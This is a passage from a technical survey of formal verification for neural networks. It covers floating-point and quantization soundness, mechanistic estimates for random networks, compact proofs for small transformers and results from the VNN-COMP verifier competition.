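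Murray tried to refute the certificates of a verifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For three image classifiers, Murray searched for pairs of images that the running network labels differently, even though the verifier certifies that every image within that distance of one of them gets the same label. Murray stopped the search after finding 30 pairs per classifier in each number format.

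| Format | u | γ for 784 terms | Distance between the two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2⁻⁵³ | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | about 0.6 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The safety reserve therefore does not make the certificates sound. But the standard distances for these classifiers are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least 70,000 times larger than the distances for float32. Murray also searched within the standard distance of every certified test image, using only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and found no counterexamples. The search could have missed some, but probably few or none, because most of the images pass the check by a comfortable margin and the rounding errors are tiny.

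The result changed when Murray altered the parameters to magnify rounding errors about a million times. The exact outputs hardly changed and the Lipschitz constants L stayed the same, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from safe ones. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion-MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10.

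### Certificates that allow for rounding

Replacing L with a larger constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, while L·ε shrinks to zero with ε. Murray instead keeps L for the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The new certificate requires

margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the certified input and E₂ limits it at every input within distance ε. Both are necessary because the proof starts from a computed margin at one input and has to guarantee a computed margin at another. Suppose that the margin is 0.35, L is 1 and ε is 0.3. The original check passes with 0.05 to spare, but if E₁ and E₂ add up to 0.08, the new check refuses the certificate.

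To calculate the allowance, Murray follows the rounding error from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most about its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. It then adds new error that grows with the number and magnitude of its inputs. If every layer can double the length of a vector, an error from the first of ten layers can be 512 times as large after the last. Depth matters less when the layers do not stretch their inputs. The method also checks that no value exceeds the largest number the format can store.

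A certificate guarantees that the running network gives the same label to every input within distance ε that the format can represent. The error bound holds for any order of addition, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only sums added in sequence. The certifier is a Python program and has no machine-checked proof.

Murray tested six networks in float32. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters. The table shows the share of test inputs that each method certifies.

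| Dataset | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64, which is almost exact. Comparing the two runs gives a tighter limit on the error at the certified input, and the float64 run gives the actual sizes of the activations.

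The rounding allowance lowers the CIFAR-10 result by 27 percentage points. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only 1.2 points, so network size does not explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which can be about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times ε for EMNIST. The average rounding allowance is slightly larger than L·ε, the allowance for changing the image, on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of L·ε on EMNIST. The measurements recover about half of the loss on CIFAR-10, which means that pessimistic bounds, not actual rounding errors, cause much of it.

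The loss also rose, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, when Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons. With measurements, the loss never exceeded 1.4 points.

The certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after an initial calculation of at most about three minutes per network. ERAN, an older verifier that can also allow for rounding, takes 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding to each product in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate quickly. Its verified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST falls from 49.43% in exact arithmetic to 17.49% in float32, even though Murray's configuration leaves out some of the rounding. The configuration also permits smaller changes to the images, so it does not put ERAN at a disadvantage.

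Neither program loses any certificates by allowing for rounding in float64, but neither certifies anything in float16. Murray's certifier rejects the CIFAR-10 network in float16 because the network has 3,072 inputs, and multiplying that number by the unit roundoff u gives 1.5.

Murray's theorem assumes that the activation function introduces no rounding, which is true of ReLU. It does not yet cover smooth activations such as tanh, or skip connections. It also assumes standard floating-point rules, which some software breaks to save time. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small float32 and float64 results with zero. Murray extends the bounds to this case, but without a machine-checked proof. Low-precision accelerators, and processors that merge several operations into one, need further analysis.

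*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses mixed-integer programming, in which only some variables must be whole numbers. Its tool, FMIPVerify, replaces floating-point calculations with intervals of real numbers that allow for rounding, then translates the resulting network exactly into a mixed-integer program. A proof covers the network with rounding, but an apparent counterexample may come from an interval that is too wide. FMIPVerify was much better at verifying floating-point ReLU networks than MIPVerify, an established complete verifier. According to Murray, however, the test images had only 7 × 7 pixels, and the networks were about a tenth the size of those in Murray's experiments.

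Even if this method soundly describes the network's rounding, the solver's own calculations can still contain errors, because mixed-integer solvers typically use floating point.

Manino and colleagues instead treat the network as software in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). They translate networks into C and give them to general program verifiers, which can follow each floating-point operation. Murray notes that their largest network has 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solve few of the test questions.

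### Quantization as a staircase

Quantization stores weights and activations as small integers, often 8 bits each, to save memory and time. Each integer stands for a multiple of a fixed step size s, so an activation z becomes s · round(z/s), and values outside the available range move to its nearest end. Rounding turns the ReLU's slope into a staircase. An activation has two levels in a binarized network and 256 with 8 bits. If the 256 levels cover the range from 0 to 6, they are about 0.024 apart, which is about 50,000 times the spacing between float32 numbers near 6.

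Rounding the hidden outputs of f to one decimal place is enough to change its verdicts in both directions:

| Property | Original f | Hidden outputs rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Output ≥ −0.48 on [0, 0.46]² | holds: the lowest output is −0.46 | violated: −0.5 at (0.46, 0) |
| Output ≥ −0.42 on [0, 0.44]² | violated: −0.44 at (0.44, 0) | holds: the lowest output is −0.4 |

More precision does not always make a property more likely to hold. If the hidden outputs are rounded to whole numbers, 0.46 becomes 0 and the first property holds, as it does in exact arithmetic, but it fails with rounding to one decimal place. Checking a network at two levels of precision therefore does not show whether a property holds at a level between them.

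Murray's float16 results show the same problem in trained networks. Murray rounded the float32 weights to float16 but used Lipschitz constants from the original verifier. Certificates failed at distances of up to 0.009, about 4,500 times the largest distance at which they failed in float32. Float16 has many more levels than an 8-bit format. Quantizing a network can change its labels even if training accounts for quantization.

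Unlike floating-point sums, integer sums do not depend on the order of addition, as long as the total fits in the available bits. A sum of 784 products of 8-bit integers always fits in 32 bits, so two machines compute the same function if they also use the same rules for rescaling and rounding between layers. An exact description of the integer network can then cover both machines.

Mistry, Saha and Biswas take this approach for integer-only processors in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. They translate every rounding operation of the quantized network into a mixed-integer program, so a proof applies to the network that the device runs. Their method solved significantly more verification problems than earlier bit-level methods on most benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the time on problems that both could solve.

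Even an exact description of the integer network assumes that its stored weights do not change. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, which either proves that an attacker cannot succeed by flipping bits in memory or identifies every vulnerable parameter.

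## Bias-free networks with random and with trained weights

Hardness theorems and rounding bounds apply to a network regardless of where its weights came from, but other results depend on whether the weights are random or trained. Random weights have a known distribution, which makes it possible to predict how a large number of them behave together, while trained weights may contain regularities that shorten a proof.

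Researchers have studied bias-free networks with both random and trained weights, but mostly through averages over inputs, such as a network's mean output or its accuracy. Verification is about every input. The share of inputs that violate a property is also an average, though, and for a finite input set the property holds exactly when this share is zero. A proof that the share is at most 5% limits the number of counterexamples, but an estimate does not, even if the estimate is zero.

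### Following a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center study wide networks with random weights. The input, the output and each of the L hidden layers have n neurons. The networks have no biases, each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Their program receives the weights of one such network and estimates its mean output over all inputs. Averaging over the weights as well would make the problem trivial, because each output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative and the average would be zero.

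The usual method is sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. Its mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Wu and colleagues instead produce a mechanistic estimate, calculating the average from the weights without running any samples.

If a neuron's total is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its mean output after the ReLU is

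μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. The formula is enough for the small networks in the opening example. In the bias-free network g, both totals have mean 0 and variance 2, so each neuron outputs 0.564 on average and the mean of g is exactly 0. In f, the bias lowers the mean of the first total to −1, which reduces that neuron's mean output to 0.200. The mean of f is therefore about −0.365.

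These values are exact because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron adds up ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian. In a wide random network, it adds many weakly related terms, so the sum is still close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues use cumulants to describe how the sum's distribution differs from a Gaussian. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. All higher cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

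The program updates the cumulants twice per layer. Multiplying by the weight matrix W turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, and higher-order cumulants follow a similar rule. This step adds no error. For the activation function, the program uses a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian averages, and drops the later terms.

Keeping only the first term of the series works well for the covariance of two different neurons. Suppose their totals have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The first term multiplies this covariance by each neuron's probability of being on, which gives 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The true covariance of the outputs is 0.0258. For the variance of a single neuron, the same shortcut gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. Widening the network shrinks the covariances between different neurons and so makes the shortcut more accurate for them, but it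 doesn't help with the variances, so the program calculates the variances separately. It treats repeated neurons in higher cumulants in a similar way, and for some settings it also tracks one number from the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed these corrections, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the program tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², which is longer by a factor of n. The result requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and at least some fixed power of 1/n.

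The proof also assumes polynomial activation functions, and the ReLU is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe the theorem extends to general activation functions, but for now only experiments support the method for ReLU networks.

Even for polynomial activations, the theorem bounds only the average error over random weights, so the result for any particular network remains an estimate without an error bound.

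### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples, using five random seeds. At width 256, the best versions of their method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the method became less efficient than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the method was still better than sampling with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller because much of the code was inefficient.

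The experiment closest to verification concerns rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer with step functions that output 1 when their total input exceeds 3, so the mean output is the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such input. But at small enough probabilities, none of the methods they tried was much better than guessing zero. A very low estimate also does not rule out a counterexample.

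The method depends little on the biases being zero. Wu and colleagues also tested it on tanh networks, which need biases to avoid a mean output of zero, and gave them random biases from the second layer on. Adding a constant to a random quantity shifts its mean and leaves its higher cumulants unchanged, so the program only has to add each bias to its estimate of the neuron's mean, as in the calculation for f above. The results resembled those for ReLU networks. Leaving out the biases of a ReLU network is realistic before training, because they commonly start at zero. Since the tanh biases were random, the experiment does not cover biases learned in training.

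The method works badly on narrow or deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Going from four to eight hidden layers at width 256 doubles L/n from 1/64 to 1/32, which multiplies this conjectured bound by 16 when K = 4. With 12 hidden layers of 16 neurons, L/n is 0.75, so (L/n)ᴷ shrinks slowly as K grows, and tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Sampling avoids this problem because its error doesn't grow with depth.

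### Why trained networks remain open

Training can make neurons depend on each other in ways that are very unlikely in a wide random network. Suppose that a neuron in the second hidden layer computes

ReLU(−ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) = ReLU(−|x|),

which is 0 for every x. If x is standard Gaussian, the total −|x| has mean −0.80 and variance 0.36. A Gaussian total with that mean and variance would be positive about 9% of the time, and the neuron's mean output would be about 0.026. The neuron satisfies the property "the output is never positive", but the mean and variance of its total do not reveal this. Making the layer wider does not prevent the problem, because training can set this neuron's other weights close to zero.

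Wu and colleagues tested their method during training by fitting a network with hidden layers of 8 neurons to a random one with hidden layers of 16. At each step, they used the estimated error instead of one measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover random networks and not partly trained ones.

For trained networks, they propose treating the weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random part. Finding the structured part would probably require a record of the training process. They leave this to future work, along with networks whose weights an adversary has chosen.

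### A trained network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* approaches trained networks from the other end of the scale. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for researchers who want to explain a network completely. The family that the centre has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step:

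new h = ReLU(Wh + wx).

Here, x is the number just read and h contains the values of the hidden neurons, which start at zero. After the last number, another weight matrix turns h into one score per position. The network has no biases.

The smallest network in this study has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Let D be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network's answer is correct when D has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

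Because ReLU neurons are homogeneous, an analyst can rescale them so that their input weights are 1 and −1 without changing the scores. If x₀ is positive, the hidden neurons after both steps are

A = ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and B = ReLU(rx₀ − x₁),

and D = −uA + vB. The trained weights make u and v positive, p at most 1 and r at least 1. This gives three cases:

| Position of x₁ | Neurons on | D | Answer |
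|---|---|---|---|
| above rx₀ | A | −u(x₁ − px₀), negative | correct |
| between px₀ and rx₀ | A and B | (up + vr)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ | depends on the weights |
| below px₀ | B | v(rx₀ − x₁), positive | correct |

Negative values of x₀ give three more cases of the same kind, with two other weights in place of p and r. In total, rays from the origin divide the plane into six regions, and mistakes are possible only in the two that contain the line x₀ = x₁.

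In the middle row, the network is always correct if up + vr equals u + v. Training brought the two sums to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹) of each other, so D changes sign along a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048 instead of 1. The angle between the two lines is about half of 1/2,048 radians. This gap appears on each side of the origin, so the two gaps total about 1/2,048 radians out of the 2π radians in a full circle. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the expected error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

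The case analysis is a proof in exact arithmetic, and the error rate would also be exact if it were calculated from the exact coefficients instead of "about one part in 2¹¹". Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match the precision of the rough calculation. The analysis also shows where to find counterexamples. If the slope were exactly 1 + 1/2,048 for positive inputs, the network would give the wrong answer at x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 1 + 1/4,096, and at every positive multiple of that input.

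If p, r and the corresponding weights for negative x₀ are 1, and u = v = 2, then D = 2(x₀ − x₁), which can be wrong only if the numbers are tied. So a perfect network for this task needs no biases, because multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor does not change which is second-largest. With non-zero biases, the boundaries might not all pass through the origin, and the error rate would no longer be a simple angle.

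The Alignment Research Center also measures, in bits, how much information an explanation takes from the weights without explaining it. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four outer regions takes 4, and the two near-equalities take about 11 each, for a total of about 40. The centre considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the amount of selection that training performed, which is plausibly true here.

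### Where understanding stops

A recurrent network applies its hidden layer once for every number in the sequence, so it behaves like a deeper network when the sequence is longer. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the sequence's length, so checking them individually soon becomes impractical.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers reduced the number of cases by using approximate symmetries in its weights. Their estimate of its accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the network, although they are less sure of this than they were for the smaller one. They also used their analysis to build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

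The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, approximately follow these rules:

- new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the rules give:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
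|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Three other neurons approximately compute a maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 7 uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, while neurons 6 and 1 each leave out one recent number. Leaving out a number is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The researchers built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima that leave out one number. It has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate.

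The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it cannot work in exactly the same way. The researchers have not explained 11 of these neurons, most of which have many strong connections. Their rules for the other five are approximate, and they have not worked out how much the approximations affect the answer. They have therefore not adequately estimated the network's accuracy from its weights. They say that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

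By comparison, a random network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has 327,680 weights, and Wu and colleagues estimate its mean output far more efficiently than sampling does. The number of weights is therefore not the main obstacle. However, the two networks differ in architecture as well as training. The 432-parameter network is narrow and applies the same hidden-layer weights ten times, so the theorem about wide random networks would not cover it even if its weights were random.

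### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer uses attention, which assigns a weight to each item in a sequence and takes a weighted average of vectors that represent the items. Each of the 151 has one layer, a single attention head and about 8,000 parameters. They keep the skip connection, the vectors that mark each item's position and the softmax function that produces the attention weights, but have no biases, normalization or MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons that usually follow attention).

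Each theorem gives a lower bound b on a particular network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. Its proof combines a mathematical argument that holds for any weights in this architecture with a calculation on that network's weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation, and they call short proofs compact proofs.

The longest proof consists of running the network on every sequence. Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the network works. The network gives more attention weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the largest number is 50, it gets about 53% of the attention when the other three are 49, and about 93% when they are 47.

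One shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. The network is correct on 50, 20, 30, 10 if it is correct on simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10, which contain at most three different numbers. The proof reduces the work further by assuming the least favourable order of the numbers. The amount of calculation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the sequence length.

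Still shorter proofs assume the worst case for each part of the network separately, which can lose a lot of precision. Suppose y is 0 or 1 and two parts contribute 10y and −10y. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives 0 + (−10) = −10. Interval arithmetic is imprecise for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums. In this example, that gives the correct answer, 0.

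The table shows the average results for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| At most three different numbers (cubic) | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Separate worst cases, averages moved | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Separate worst cases, averages not moved | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Cheapest treatment of attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations a further sixteenfold lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The guarantees are lower because the shorter proofs cannot rule out as many mistakes, not because the networks make more of them. The networks are 99.92% accurate on average, so the property "the answer is always correct" is false for a typical one, which has about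 13,000 counterexamples.

The savings grow with the length of the sequence. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average. However, the program uses floating-point arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the difference between floating-point and real numbers to future work.

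### How small errors weaken a proof

A compact proof has to allow for the parts of the network that its explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues assume that these parts always have the most harmful effect possible. When they experimentally set one small component to zero, the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof cannot rely on such a measurement without checking every case.

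The matrix of attention scores shows how quickly worst cases accumulate. It is close to a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. This pattern represents the size of the number being attended to and is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so approximating the whole matrix by it causes only a small error. But the matrix is a product of four smaller ones. Approximating each of them separately would be faster than multiplying them out, but the worst-case error of the product is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

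A simple calculation shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum over three indices that each take 32 values, so it has 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term is noise of size 1 with an independent random sign, most of the noise cancels and the total is typically about √32,768, or 181. A proof that uses only the size of each term has to allow for a total of 32,768. In a random network, we can assume this cancellation, at least on average, because we know the distribution of the weights. The noise in a trained network has no such distribution, so the cancellation has to be proved from the actual weights.

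Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical behaviour, which would produce estimates instead of proofs.

They also use their bounds to judge explanations. Among proofs of the same type, networks whose attention matrix was closer to the single pattern had tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents compact proofs as a way to measure whether an explanation is accurate and simple. The link between good explanations and tight bounds is harder to see across different types of proof, because proofs that use more understanding are usually shorter and have weaker bounds. A weak bound can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or just that the proof is very short.

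### Adding a layer of neurons

A follow-up project, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), restores one of the missing components by studying transformers with an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The task is to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. The paper simplifies attention by giving every item the same fixed weight, and its equations contain no biases or normalization.

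In the trained network, each neuron mostly responds to a wave of one frequency k. For the inputs a and b, its total is approximately proportional to

cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ),

where the phase φ differs between neurons. The first factor is the same for all neurons with that frequency. Because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, the absolute value of this factor can move outside it. A non-zero bias in the neuron would prevent this step, so the simplification does real work in the argument.

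What remains is a sum over the phases. Yip and colleagues interpret each neuron as a rectangle under a curve, so that the sum approximates the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle of phases. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. The trained network therefore adds numbers by numerical integration.

This explanation leads to a proof that takes time at most linear in the number of parameters and doesn't require running all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The curve's slope is always between -2 and 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area. The proof covers only the part of the ReLU that behaves like an absolute value, since the rest is linear and easy to calculate separately. For the four main frequencies of one network, the proved bounds on the relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual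 errors are between 0.03 and 0.05.

The bounds are about 10 to 20 times too large because they do not account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. They also limit the error of the MLP's calculation, not the share of wrong answers, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues. Yip and colleagues know that the network answers every pair of inputs correctly from running all of them, not from the bounds.

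The explanation fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. In these 100 networks, the actual error was below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies, and the median proved error was 0.40.

### Structure and noise after training

A natural way to extend random-network theory would be to subtract the structure that researchers have identified and treat the rest as random, but the rest may also have structure. In the addition networks, each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and weakly to others. In about 84% of the neurons, the strongest of these weaker responses is at exactly twice the main frequency, and its phase is closely tied to the main phase.

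This weaker wave also has a function. The main frequency contributes

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

to the score of each possible answer c, which barely distinguishes the answers when the first factor is close to zero. The wave at twice the frequency contributes a multiple of −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)). When the first factor above is close to zero, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so this contribution favours the correct answer just where the main one is weak. The formula for the main frequencies accounts for 86% of the variation in the scores, while cos(k(a + b − c)) without the weakening factor accounts for 98%. An estimate that treated the weaker wave as independent noise would miss its effect on accuracy.

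Other parts of the same network do look random. The gaps between neighbouring phases for one main frequency have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. These two values would also be similar if the phases were independent and spread uniformly around a circle. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) uses such random phases in idealized ReLU networks for modular addition, built from cosine and square waves, and proves that the networks' accuracy almost surely becomes perfect as the number of neurons goes to infinity.

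That theorem assumes exact waves and independent phases, so it does not establish the accuracy of any trained network with a finite number of neurons. Yip and colleagues use the trained weights to measure the phases and the departures from their formula. Their bound therefore needs no assumption about randomness, but it is much larger than the actual error.

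## How verifiers fare on trained networks

Gross et al. and Yip et al. proved facts about small networks after working out how those networks compute their answers. General-purpose verifiers work directly on a trained network, biases included, without such an explanation. Worst-case theorems predict that some verification questions take exponential time, but not how often such questions arise for trained networks.

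### Bounding and splitting

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's total over the whole input set. If l is at least 0, the neuron is on for every allowed input and its ReLU returns the total unchanged. If u is at most 0, the neuron always outputs 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is undecided.

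For an undecided neuron, the verifier encloses the ReLU between straight lines. The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Combining such lines across all layers gives a linear bound on the output. If this bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. The neuron is linear in each case, so the new bounds are usually tighter. It keeps splitting cases this way until it has proved the property in every case or found a counterexample. With k undecided neurons, the verifier may need 2ᵏ cases.

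The network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the opening example shows the effect of a split. Suppose each input may differ by up to 0.15 from its value at (0.6, 0.2), and the property to verify is "output ≤ −0.08". The first neuron's total lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so that neuron is undecided. The second neuron's total lies between 0.1 and 0.7, so that neuron is always on.

| Method | Upper bound on f |
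|---|---|
| Separate interval for each neuron | 0 |
| Upper line for the undecided neuron | −0.05 |
| Splitting the undecided neuron | −0.1 |

Only splitting on the first neuron proves the property. If the neuron is off, f equals x₂ − x₁, which is at most −0.1 on this square. If it is on, f equals 2x₂ − 1, which is at most −0.3.

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes such bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor. It also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. Some verifiers split the input box instead of the neurons, which works well when there are few inputs.

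### Which neurons stay undecided

For a neuron in the first layer with weights w and bias b, the total at the centre c of the input box is w·c + b. Changing every input by up to ε changes this total by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The neuron is undecided if this amount is larger than the absolute value of the total at the centre. For boxes around (0.6, 0.2), this gives:

| Total of the neuron | Value at the centre | Undecided when ε is above |
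|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The network f uses the neurons in the second and fourth rows. It has no undecided neurons at ε = 0.05, one at 0.15 and two at 0.25. Deleting the bias of −1 makes the first neuron easier to decide, and so does changing the bias to −2. A bias makes verification harder when it brings the total near zero for the inputs in question, and easier when it moves the total away.

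Around the zero input, only the bias can decide a first-layer neuron. Without a bias, any such neuron with a non-zero weight has a total of 0 at the centre, so it is undecided for every positive ε.

In deeper layers, the ranges depend on the bounds for earlier layers, so errors accumulate. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues measured this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), using networks trained on handwritten digits. An improved form of interval arithmetic overestimated the number of undecided neurons by less than 0.4% in the first two layers, but by up to 36.8% in the third, where the simple form overestimated it by 128.5%.

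### Results of the annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 questions.

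The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 questions, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. PyRAT came next with 2,679. The median tool solved 1,776, although many tools did not attempt every benchmark.

The results vary widely between benchmarks. The table shows those of α,β-CROWN.

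| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability, ReLU | 275 | 6 | ring-shaped regions of states | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classification, ReLU | 4,000 | 30 | boxes around variants of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, ReLU | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, ReLU | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to one, several or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
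| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, ReLU | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarized | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | changes of 1 to 15 grey levels | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | changes of 1/255 to all pixels | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Six benchmarks use networks with at most six inputs. Some of these networks have more than 60 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved 390 of the 391 questions in these benchmarks. This fits the theorem of Froese and colleagues that the exponent in the worst-case running time grows with the number of inputs. But a network with few inputs can still be hard to verify if the input set is large. On the drone benchmark, with only 275 parameters, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 questions, and no other tool solved more than 9.

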